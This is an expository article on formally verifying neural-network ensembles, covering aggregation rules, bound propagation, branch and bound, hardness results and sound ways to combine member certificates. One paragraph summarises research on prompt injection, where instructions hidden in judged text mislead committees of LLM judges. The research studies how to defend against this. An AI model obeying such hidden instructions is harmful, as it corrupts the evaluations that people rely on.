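# Verifying Ensembles of Neural Networks by Dividing the Problem and Reusing Partial Results

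## What it means to verify an ensemble, and why it is hard

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove by calculation that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some infinite set, which testing can only sample. Much of the work addresses a well-known weakness of classifiers, which may label an image correctly but mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs a fixed rule combines into one decision. Engineers use ensembles because separately trained members tend to make different mistakes, and they hope that an ensemble will also withstand small malicious changes better than a single network does. In principle, a verifier can settle whether it does, one input at a time. But verifiers already struggle with single networks, and an ensemble contains several.

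### Networks, members and aggregation rules

Nearly all the work on this subject concerns ReLU networks, which pass numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's values x and computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which the input (1, −5) becomes (−8, 1) after the first weighted sums, (0, 1) after the ReLUs and (6, 3) at the output, so the answer is the first class.

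An ensemble has k members, M₁, …, Mₖ. On input x, member i chooses the class Mᵢ(x) and gives each class j a score Zᵢ(x)ⱼ. The aggregation rule turns these into the ensemble's decision M(x). *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) defines unanimity, majority and averaging. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) examines two other rules, weighted votes and cascades.

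| Rule | The ensemble's decision M(x) |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | y if M₁(x) = … = Mₖ(x) = y; otherwise reject the input |
| Majority | y if #{i : Mᵢ(x) = y} > k/2; otherwise reject the input |
| Weighted vote | the y that maximises the sum of wᵢ over all members i with Mᵢ(x) = y |
| Averaging | the j that maximises (Z₁(x)ⱼ + … + Zₖ(x)ⱼ) / k |
| Cascade | Mᵢ(x) for the first i that obtains a robustness certificate at x, with a fallback if none does |

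We can't say whether an ensemble is robust until we fix the rule for combining its members' outputs, because different rules can give different results for the same outputs. Suppose that two of three members score class A above class B by 0.1, and the third scores B above A by 1. A majority vote gives A. Averaging gives B, because the third member's margin is larger than the other two combined. A rule that requires unanimity rejects the input.

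Rejection also changes what counts as a failure. Jonas and Evans treat a unanimity ensemble as robust if no permitted change to the input makes all members agree on the same wrong class. If the members disagree, the ensemble rejects the input, and this definition does not count that as an error. This is reasonable where a person can take over, but it gives no protection against an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering.

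### The query and its possible answers

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the network's output should have for every input in the region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. If it shows that none exists, it issues a certificate.

The most important property here is local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network correctly classifies as class t, the region usually contains every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. For each rival class j, the margin is the score of t minus the score of j. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, define the network as robust if the smallest of these margins stays above zero everywhere in the region. For an averaging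 ensemble, the margin is the mean of the members' margins. A voting ensemble discards the scores, so the verifier has to account for how many members can change their vote at the same input.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound verifier may be incomplete, in which case it sometimes returns "unknown".

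Soundness is somewhat harder to achieve than to define. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest in which organisers run research verifiers on shared problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, the organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, as incorrect or missing a counterexample. That category combines different faults, so the 94 are not all false proofs. Another entrant, SobolBox, infers its positive verdicts from sampled outputs, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound.

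Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness, so it depends on the verifier as well as the model. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. A convolutional network called CNN-7 has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. A wider version has a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. However, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of the test inputs for CNN-7 and 14.33% for the wider network. These figures don't establish which network is more robust, because the wider network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.61%, well above the 66.04% already proved for CNN-7, if all its unresolved properties were true.

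### What a verifier does with one neuron

Verification is hard because of the ReLU, which gives each neuron two phases. A neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive, and it then passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

Let two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], let z = 2x₁ − x₂, and let y = ReLU(z). Bound propagation computes the range of z from the ranges of the inputs, then continues layer by layer to the output. Here z ranges over [−1, 2]. If z were 2x₁ − x₂ + 2, its range would be [1, 4], so the neuron would be active on the whole region and the verifier could replace y with z. If z were 2x₁ − x₂ − 3, its range would be [−4, −1] and y would always be zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function without losing precision. With no added constant, the range contains zero, so the neuron is unstable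 because it can be active or inactive depending on the input.

For an unstable neuron whose sum ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the usual remedy is a linear relaxation. The verifier forgets the bent graph of the ReLU and keeps the triangle around it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

In the example, the last bound is y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. At z = 0 the neuron outputs exactly 0, while the triangle allows values up to 2/3. The triangle contains every true value of y, so a property that holds on the triangle also holds for the neuron, which makes the method sound. It is incomplete because a property may hold for the neuron but fail elsewhere in the triangle. Fast tools use an even coarser approximation, keeping only one lower line at a time so that they can carry a single linear bound through many layers.

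Now suppose the margin is m = y − z/2 + 1/4, where a stable neuron elsewhere in the layer carries z forward. The true margin has a minimum of 1/4, at z = 0. A verifier that keeps the lower line y ≥ z obtains only m ≥ z/2 + 1/4, and this bound is −1/4 at z = −1, so the verifier raises a false alarm.

Splitting removes it. If the neuron is inactive, then z lies in [−1, 0], y is 0, and m = 1/4 − z/2, which is at least 1/4. If the neuron is active, then z lies in [0, 2], y equals z, and m = 1/4 + z/2, which is also at least 1/4. Together the two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds. In this small example, a better linear bound would also have worked, since y ≥ z/2 is valid and gives m ≥ 1/4 immediately. Tuning the slopes of such bounds is one of the main techniques in α,β-CROWN. But when unstable neurons feed into other unstable neurons, the slack accumulates from layer to layer,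 and in general no choice of slopes removes all of it.

Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly. The verifier bounds the whole query, then splits any part whose bound is inconclusive and bounds the new parts. Zhang and colleagues follow the procedure on a small network whose output O should satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0. The first bound is −2.1, and the proposed counterexample is spurious. Splitting on one neuron gives two parts, both still inconclusive. Splitting each of those gives four parts with bounds of 0.4, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.4. The two positive parts need no more work. The part at −1.4 contains a real counterexample, so the verifier reports that the property is false without resolving the part at −0.3. When a property is true, the verifier can't stop early like this, because it has to close every branch before it can issue a certificate.

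The procedure is sound as long as the bounds are sound and the cases cover every possibility. It is complete because a network has finitely many neurons, and once the verifier has fixed all their phases, the network is linear and the bound is exact. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, split the range of an input variable as well as neuron phases. Splitting inputs works well for networks with only a few of them, but badly for images, where halving the range of one pixel fixes the phases of very few neurons. They also warn that many splits do not help, because one or even both parts can take as long to solve as the undivided problem.

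### NP-completeness and its consequences

With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and there is strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid searching through them in all cases. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time on every instance, and such an algorithm for one would give one for all of them.

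Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The first half shows that a counterexample, if one exists, is easy to confirm. Sälzer and Lange use the list of phases as the evidence, because fixing the phases makes the whole query linear, and a linear program can then determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies it. The second half shows that the problem is as hard as any in its class by building networks that encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-term clauses can be made true.

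Simplifying the network does not make verification tractable. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests whether hard cases depend on implausibly exact weights by adding small random noise to every weight and constant. Even with this noise, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network.

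These results all concern the worst case. Under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, they rule out a complete verifier that is fast on every query. They do not show that the networks people actually train are among the hard ones, and Soltanalian explicitly declines to claim this. NP-completeness alone also does not establish how quickly verification time grows. Amir and colleagues write that the difficulty of verifying an ensemble grows exponentially with the number of members. This is a fair description of the worst case for known complete methods, but it is not a law established by measurement.

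In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with just 128 hidden neurons, so the percentage is weak evidence of how well the verifier handles large networks.

Theoretical results suggest that the difficulty of verification depends on both the number of ReLU neurons and the input dimension. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, however many purely linear neurons the network has. For two classes of network, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) gives algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*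 (2025) proves that simple enumeration has essentially the best possible dependence on input dimension. Combining networks into an ensemble multiplies the number of neurons but does not change the input dimension.

### Why divide the problem

Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with 20 unstable neurons in the region of interest. If the verifier treats the members separately, it faces at most 5 × 2²⁰ combinations of phases, about 5.2 million, which a computer can work through. If it treats them together, it faces up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to work through.

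The comparison explains the appeal of dividing the problem, but it exaggerates the gain. All five members receive the same input, and most combinations of their phases cannot occur. Suppose each member has one hidden layer and there are five inputs. Every unstable neuron then changes phase across a flat boundary in a five-dimensional space. By a standard result in geometry, 100 such boundaries cut the space into at most 79,375,496 pieces. The 20 boundaries of one member cut it into at most 21,700 pieces, which gives 108,500 for all five members. Dividing the problem therefore reduces the maximum number of pieces by a factor of about 730, instead of 10²³. For images, which have thousands of inputs, this geometric limit does not lower the number of combinations.

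In practice, verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually. If a bound proves the property after the verifier has fixed three of 20 phases, that one calculation rules out 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations. Fixing one neuron's phase may also narrow the ranges of later neurons enough to make them stable. The time a query takes depends on how early these reductions happen, so it can't be predicted from the number of combinations alone.

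The two counts also apply to different questions. Five separate searches each prove something about one network, and the aggregation rule determines whether those results together certify the ensemble. Researchers have tried four approaches. The first and most direct is to certify each member separately and combine the verdicts. The second is to join the members into one composite network and verify that, which preserves the interactions between members but makes the query much larger. The third is to change the ensemble instead of the verifier, by training or constructing the members so that separate proofs are sufficient. The fourth is to keep partial results from one query, such as ranges of neuron values already proved safe or combinations of phases already shown to be impossible, and use them to shorten the next.

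## Certifying each member separately and combining the verdicts

The first approach uses an existing verifier. An engineer runs it on each member over the same region, then works out from the separate verdicts what must hold for the combined decision.

The main attraction of certifying members separately is that it takes relatively little computation. Five members need five queries, none larger than the query for a single network, and five machines can run them simultaneously because no query depends on another's result. A sixth member adds one query. If the engineer retrains one member, the certificates of the others remain valid.

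The members can also be different kinds of model, such as a decision tree and a convolutional network, each with a verifier suited to it. This works when the ensemble's output at an input depends only on the class each member chooses there and whether that member's verifier issues a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* calls such ensembles "query-access". If a verifier runs out of time, the engineer counts that member as uncertified, which can weaken the combined result but can't make it false. The members' verdicts don't depend on how the ensemble counts votes, so the engineer can compare several voting rules without repeating any query.

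The remaining step is to combine the verdicts soundly. Call a member certified for class y at x₀ if it chooses y there and its verifier has proved that it chooses y throughout the region. A certified member's vote is therefore fixed. An uncertified member could vote for any class, and the verdicts do not rule out that all the uncertified members vote for the same wrong class at the same input, so a sound voting rule has to assume that they do.

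### Unanimity and majority with rejection

An engineer verifying a unanimity ensemble can stop as soon as one member is certified for the correct class t. That member votes for t at every input in the region, so the members can never all agree on a wrong class, which is the only failure under Jonas and Evans's definition.

Failing to certify the members separately does not show that the ensemble lacks robustness. Suppose that one of two members errs only in one corner of the region and the other only in the opposite corner. Neither is robust, but they never err on the same input, so the ensemble is robust by the definition. Jonas and Evans warn that separate certification may substantially underestimate robustness for this reason, especially when the members' errors barely overlap.

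A certificate for one member also guarantees less for the ensemble than for that member. It shows that the ensemble never gives a wrong answer in the region, but the ensemble might still reject every input there except x₀. Proving that the ensemble answers t throughout the region requires certificates for all n members.

For a majority vote with rejection, Jonas and Evans require ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 members certified for t, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. These members form a majority for t wherever the attacker moves the input. If n is even, this is one more than their own definition of robustness requires. The definition only forbids a majority for a wrong class, and if n/2 members always vote for t, the remaining n/2 are too few to form one. With two members, for example, a majority must be unanimous, so one certificate is enough, but the formula gives two. The additional certificate proves that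 the ensemble never rejects. For odd n, the two requirements are the same.

Jonas and Evans tried separate certification on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with ε = 0.1. They trained the members of each ensemble to be robust on different digits, with two digits per member in a five-member ensemble. Separate certification worked fairly well for unanimity, giving the five-member ensemble a certified accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 72.7% for a single network trained to be robust on all ten digits. For a majority vote among five members, it certified almost no test inputs.

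The members' individual results explain both outcomes. The member responsible for 0 and 5 was certifiably robust on 88.0% of those digits but on only 16.7% of the whole test set, so nearly all its certificates were for its own fifth of the data. Five members like this, with hardly any overlap, would cover about 83.5% of the test set (5 × 16.7%), close to the figure for unanimity. But a typical input has a certificate from only one of the five members, fewer than the three needed for a majority.

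However, the comparison with the single network makes the ensemble look better than it is. The single network always answers, while the five-member ensemble rejected 8.1% of the unaltered test images, and its certificates allow it to reject more under attack.

### Weighted votes

A weighted vote never rejects an input. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* gives a rule for this case that works with any number of classes. Let C_y be the total weight of the members certified for class y, and let U be the total weight of all uncertified members, including those that currently vote for y. The ensemble is certified for y if

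C_y > U + C_j for every rival class j.

The proof compares the vote at x₀ with the vote at any other input x in the region.

1. Every member certified for y at x₀ still votes for y at x, because its verifier is sound. So y receives a weight of at least C_y at x.
2. A member that votes for a rival j at x was either certified for j at x₀ or uncertified. A member certified for any other class can't have moved. So j receives a weight of at most U + C_j at x.
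3. By the condition, C_y is larger than U + C_j, so y receives more weight than j at x.
4. The same argument applies to every rival and every x in the region, so the ensemble's decision is y throughout.

Consider five members with equal votes and two classes, A and B.

| Certified for A | Certified for B | Uncertified | Test for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 > 1 + 1 | Certified |
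| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 < 2 + 1 | Not certified |

In the second row, both uncertified members may currently vote for A, which gives A a four-to-one lead. The rule still withholds the certificate because both could switch to B at the same input, and B would then win three to two. There may be no input at which both switch, but two separate verdicts of "unknown" cannot show that.

The proof uses the same weights at x₀ and at x, so the engineer has to fix them in advance. The proof does not cover an ensemble that chooses its weights for each input, for instance by giving more weight to members certified at that input. A cascade does something similar when it picks whichever member is certified at the current input, and its usual certificate is unsound.

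Some certifiers return a radius, the largest ε for which they can prove robustness, instead of a verdict for one fixed region. The voting rule extends easily to these. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) combines several groups of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, by a weighted vote between two classes. It sorts the groups' certified radii from largest to smallest and adds up their weights in that order. The ensemble's radius is the one at which the running total first exceeds half the total weight. Suppose five members with equal votes agree on a class and have radii of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The third certificate completes a majority, so the ensemble's radius is 0.3, the median. Making the most robust member even more robust wouldn't increase this radius, because that member still has only one vote.

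### Averaging

An averaging ensemble depends on how strongly each member prefers a class, so a yes or no from each verifier is not enough. For each member i and each rival class j, the engineer needs a proved lower bound mᵢⱼ on the member's margin over j throughout the region. The ensemble's margin over j is the weighted sum of the members' margins, so if the weights αᵢ are non-negative, it is at least α₁m₁ⱼ + … + αₖmₖⱼ. If this sum is positive for every rival, the ensemble is robust.

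Certifying a majority of the members separately is neither necessary nor sufficient to certify an averaging ensemble. Take three members with equal weights and one rival class. If the lower bounds on their margins over that class are 2, −0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 1/3 and the averaging ensemble is robust, although only one member is certified and an equal vote would fail the test. With bounds of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, two members are certified and the vote passes, but the mean is about −0.27, so the averaging ensemble receives no certificate.

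The scores also have to be on comparable scales. Doubling all of a network's scores changes neither its answers nor its robustness, but doubles its influence on an average. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) therefore divides each member's scores by that member's average margin over the training examples and rival classes. Its algorithm, RobBoost, then looks for the weights that give the ensemble the best certified margins.

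RobBoost keeps slightly more information than the lowest margins. For each member, bound propagation gives a linear function of the change δ to the input, and the member's margin over a given rival is at least Lᵢ · δ + cᵢ. Here cᵢ is a constant and Lᵢ is a list of numbers, one for each input coordinate. If each coordinate may change by at most ε, the lowest value of this function is cᵢ − ε‖Lᵢ‖₁, where ‖Lᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in Lᵢ. Adding up these minima gives the simple rule above. RobBoost instead adds the linear functions first and minimises once, which gives

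(α₁c₁ + … + αₖcₖ) − ε‖α₁L₁ + … + αₖLₖ‖₁.

This bound is never worse and is often better, because entries of opposite sign in different members' lists can cancel. Bound propagation, which takes most of the computation, still runs separately for each member. The members can also have different architectures, since every list Lᵢ has the same length as the input.

On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh combined 12 separately trained networks. With equal weights, 36% of the test inputs lacked a certificate of correct classification. Choosing the weights with RobBoost reduced this to 34%. This comparison shows the benefit of choosing the weights well, but not how the ensemble compares with its best member, which an engineer could deploy alone with a twelfth of the computation.

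### When a vote can certify more than its best member

If the certificates are sound, separate certification gives a correct result under any of these rules. Whether it gives a useful one depends on which inputs the members are certified for. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* presents a thought experiment with three members and 100 test inputs. Each member is correct and certified on 50 of them:

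| Member | Inputs 0–24 | Inputs 25–49 | Inputs 50–74 | Inputs 75–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second | no | yes | yes | no |
| Third | yes | no | yes | no |

On each of the first 75 inputs, two of the three members are certified for the correct class, so an equally weighted vote passes the test. The ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%, although no member's exceeds 50%.

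No arrangement of three such members could do better, because they have 150 certificates in total and the vote needs two for each input, which limits it to 75 certified inputs. If all three members were certified on the same 50 inputs, the vote would be certified only on those 50. If three members each had a certified accuracy of 33% and no two were certified on the same input, the vote would not be certified on any input.

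By the Condorcet jury theorem, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as voters are added, provided that each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, points out that the theorem does not by itself establish robustness. Members can be independently correct on unaltered inputs and still all change their answers under the same attack. To extend the theorem to robustness, Maloyan assumes that each member gives the correct answer throughout the region with probability ρ > 0.5, independently of the others. Three members with ρ = 0.6 then give a robust majority with probability 0.648, and five give one with probability 0.683.

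The requirement that ρ exceed one half matters because certified accuracy on harder data is often lower than that. Three independent members with 50% certified accuracy each give an ensemble that also has 50%, so the 75% in the thought experiment requires certificates that complement each other much better than independent ones would. Below one half, a vote among independent members is worse than any one of them. If each has 40%, for example, the vote has 35.2%.

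Maloyan also applies majority voting to committees of large language models that judge other models' answers, where an attacker hides instructions in the text to be judged. Attacks on one model, Gemma-3-4B, succeeded 73.8% of the time, and a committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. Maloyan proves that if a majority of an odd-sized committee give the same verdict and keep it under every permitted change to the text, the committee does too. The experiment does not apply this theorem, because nobody certified that the individual models would keep their verdicts. It measures how often a particular family of attacks succeeds, so it shows that diverse committees can resist known attacks but does not prove that no attack exists.

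### Sound voting on trained networks

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* tests the voting rule on small and medium-sized networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 23 configurations of data, architecture and region, neither equal votes nor learned weights gave higher certified accuracy than the best single member.

Fifteen of these configurations use networks that Wong and colleagues published in 2018 for cascades. They had trained each later member only on the examples that the earlier members could not certify. Equal voting gives these ensembles a much lower certified accuracy than their best member has alone. It drops from 95.54% to 0.01% for one MNIST ensemble with ε = 0.1, and from 46.43% to 18.58% for a CIFAR-10 ensemble with ε = 2/255. As in Jonas and Evans's five-member ensemble, the members had learned to be robust on different inputs, so a majority could rarely certify the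 same input.

For each of the other eight configurations, the researchers trained three networks of the same design on all the training data, varying only the random starting weights and the randomness of training. The table below gives their certified accuracies for six configurations, leaving out two further MNIST runs with similar results. In the last two rows, ε limits the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each coordinate.

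| Data and ε | Best member | Equal votes | Learned weights | Largest learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.94% | 94.46% | 94.94% | 0.694 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 55.24% | 56.21% | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.04% | 20.44% | 21.04% | 0.871 |
| MNIST, 1.58 (Euclidean) | 43.34% | 42.87% | 43.34% | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 (Euclidean) | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% | 0.995 |

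Equal voting now comes close to the best member's certified accuracy in most rows but never exceeds it. The ensembles did improve ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the vote classified 62.79% of unaltered images correctly, against 60.86% for the member with the best certified accuracy. In the last row, ordinary accuracy rose from 54.39% to 57.40% while certified accuracy fell by nine percentage points. Voting corrected some mistakes on unaltered images, as ensembles usually do, but most of the corrected answers lacked enough certificates to prove them robust.

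If one member holds more than half of the total weight, the ensemble's certificates are exactly that member's certificates. When that member is certified, its weight exceeds the combined weight of the others, so the ensemble is certified too. When it is uncertified, U is more than half of the total and the ensemble can't pass the test. In all 23 configurations, the training procedure gave one member more than half of the weight, usually over 0.99 in the ensembles built from cascade networks. Deleting the other members would therefore not have changed any decision.

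The paper describes this as a safe fallback, in which the procedure selects the best member if voting doesn't help. Its figures don't fully support this. In four configurations, including two in the table, the procedure chose a member with lower certified accuracy on the test set than the best member. Comparing the members on held-out data would be simpler and probably more reliable.

The paper's explanation is that a voting ensemble needs both diversity and overlap. The cascade networks lacked overlap, while the independently trained networks lacked diversity because networks with the same design and training data tend to be certified on the same easy inputs. With three equal votes, the ensemble gains the inputs on which both other members are certified but its best member is not, and loses those on which only the best member is certified. In these experiments, the losses always equaled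 or exceeded the gains.

Making the members more independent would not necessarily have helped. If three CIFAR-10 members each had a certified accuracy of 46.43%, and certification were independent across members, an equal vote would reach a certified accuracy of only about 44.7%. To do better than the best member, training would have to make two members certifiable on inputs where the third is not, as in the thought experiment. The paper leaves designing such a training method to future work.

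The results also depend on the verifier. The networks' certificates came from a fast but incomplete 2018 method, and a stronger verifier would certify more inputs for each member. This could change the overlaps and raise some members' certified accuracy above one half, where voting is more likely to help. It would also raise the best member's score, so voting might or might not beat that member.

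### Certified votes in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent success in combining members' certificates is against a different kind of attack, in which the attacker changes some of the labels in the training data (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*). The defence divides the data into separate parts and trains one member on each, so that one false label affects only one member. The ensemble then takes a majority vote.

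The older rule for such ensembles, from Levine and Feizi, assumes that one false label is always enough to change a member's vote to any class the attacker chooses. If four members vote for A and one for B, two changed votes give B the majority, so the older rule can guarantee the result against only one false label. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use each member's certifier to find how many false labels it would take to move that member's vote to each other class. Suppose that A and B are the only classes and that each of the four members voting for A would need ten false labels to switch. The attacker then needs 20 to change two votes, so the ensemble is safe against 19.

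Members generally need different numbers of false labels before their votes change, and an attacker can choose among several rival classes, so finding the successful attack that uses the fewest false labels is a combinatorial problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that it is enough to calculate, for each rival, the fewest false labels that let it overtake the original winner. The calculation can ignore whether a third class finishes ahead of both, because targeting that class would then take no more false labels. This reduces the problem to a type of knapsack problem, which their method, EnsembleCert, solves for each class in time proportional to the square of the number of members.

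On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert with ten members guaranteed the median test prediction against up to 26.5% more false labels than the older rule did with 1,000 members. The main experiments use idealised, infinitely wide networks, for which the researchers can calculate each member's resistance to false labels exactly.

This gain doesn't apply to attacks on the input. The members share no training data, so an attacker has to change labels for each one separately, and their resistances add up. But all the members receive the same altered image, so five members that each withstand a change of 0.1 do not together withstand a change of 0.5. For input attacks, the sorted list of the members' radii limits what those radii can guarantee for the vote. When the members have equal votes and choose the same class, that limit is the median radius.

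Other recent work on input attacks certifies the ensemble as a whole instead of each member separately. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, apply randomised smoothing to the whole ensemble. This method adds random noise to an input many times, records the classifier's decisions, and derives a certified radius from how often the leading class wins. The guarantee holds with high probability and applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the most frequent decision under noise. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and the lowest of their three noise levels, their best five-member ensemble reaches a certified accuracy of 51%, against 37% for a single smoothed network. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also derives one radius for a smoothed majority vote. Both methods use only the combined decision, so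 they don't have to assume that all the weaker members fail at the same input.

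## Verifying the whole ensemble as one network

To prove a property of the ensemble itself rather than of a smoothed version, an engineer can join the members into one network and give that network to an ordinary verifier. The joined network runs the members side by side on the same input.

### What separate results leave out

The best argument for a joint query is that members may err at different inputs, and separate verdicts cannot show whether they do. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and two members have these margins over the only rival class:

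m₁(x) = 4|x| − 1 and m₂(x) = 3 − 4|x|.

A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first member errs near the centre, where |x| < 1/4, and the second errs near the ends, where |x| > 3/4. Each member's lowest margin is −1, so even a perfect verifier can't certify either one. But the average of the two margins is 1 at every x.

If we replace the second member with a copy of the first, the lowest margins are still −1 and −1, but the ensemble now fails at x = 0. A rule that uses only the two lowest margins can't distinguish this ensemble from the original, so a sound rule can't verify either. Adding linear bounds, as RobBoost does, still doesn't verify the original. A linear function that stays below m₁ is at most −1 at x = 0, and one that stays below m₂ is at most −1 at both ends and therefore also at x = 0.

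A joint query can prove the first ensemble robust, but only by splitting the input range. If the verifier replaces every ReLU with its triangle relaxation, the lower bound on the average margin is still −1, because the relaxation lets the second member's value for |x| rise to 1 at x = 0. The verifier then splits on whether x is positive. Both members receive the same x, so this one split fixes the phases of all four neurons. For positive x, the margins are 4x − 1 and 3 − 4x, which average 1, and the negative half gives the same result. The proof needs both the shared input and the split, so a joint query is exact only if the verifier is complete.

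### Building the composite network

Amir and colleagues set out the construction for an averaging ensemble.

1. All members accept inputs of the same size, so the composite network has one input layer of that size, and every member reads from it.
2. The members sit side by side with no connections between them. In matrix terms, the composite network's first weight matrix stacks the members' first matrices on top of each other. Each later matrix has the members' own matrices along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
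3. The members' output scores become a hidden layer.
4. A new output layer computes, for each class j, the sum of the members' scores for j divided by k.

Averaging the members' scores is linear, so it adds no ReLU neurons. The MNIST members that Amir and colleagues trained each have 784 inputs, 30 hidden ReLU neurons and ten output scores. Five of them form a composite network with 784 inputs, 150 ReLU neurons, 50 intermediate scores and ten averages. The robustness query is then the same as for any other network.

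To check for a unanimous error, the engineer leaves out the averaging layer and keeps all 50 scores as outputs. For each wrong class, the verifier looks for an input at which every member scores that class highest. Amir and colleagues use a related query for pairs of members to check whether both can be wrong at the same input, even if they choose different wrong classes. To save time, they test only the class that came second on the unaltered image, so a negative answer leaves the other eight wrong classes unchecked.

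### Votes and softmax averages

A majority vote is harder to encode because a member's vote jumps from one class to another as its scores change. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, give this difficulty as a reason to verify averages instead, because the number of possible vote patterns grows quickly. Five members choosing among ten classes can produce 100,000 patterns.

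A verifier doesn't have to list them, however. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let bᵢⱼ be a variable that is either 0 or 1, and let H be a large constant. The constraints

Zᵢ(x)ⱼ ≥ Zᵢ(x)ₗ − H(1 − bᵢⱼ) for every class l

force member i to prefer class j when bᵢⱼ = 1, and have no effect when bᵢⱼ = 0. Adding b₁ⱼ + … + b₅ⱼ ≥ 3 makes the solver look for an input at which at least three of five members choose the wrong class j. The constant H must be at least as large as any difference between two scores in the region. If it is too small, the constraints can exclude a real counterexample and the verifier may issue a false certificate. The encoding is compact, but the solver still has to search over the new variables as well as the ReLU phases.

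Averaging probabilities causes a different problem. Most classifiers convert their scores z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities with the softmax function, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)). Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so a verifier can ignore it for a single network, but not for an ensemble, where averaging probabilities can select a different class than averaging scores. For example, suppose there are two classes and three members, whose margins for class A over class B are 2, 2 and −5. The average margin is negative, so averaging the scores gives B. The members' probabilities for A are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.01, so averaging the probabilities gives A, with about 0.59.

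The softmax is not piecewise linear, so splitting on ReLU phases does not make it linear. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) enclose it between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, which an optimiser can handle efficiently together with the ReLU triangles. They tested these bounds on ensembles of five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the first 100 test images of each, to study how far a small change to an image could worsen the ensemble's predicted probabilities.

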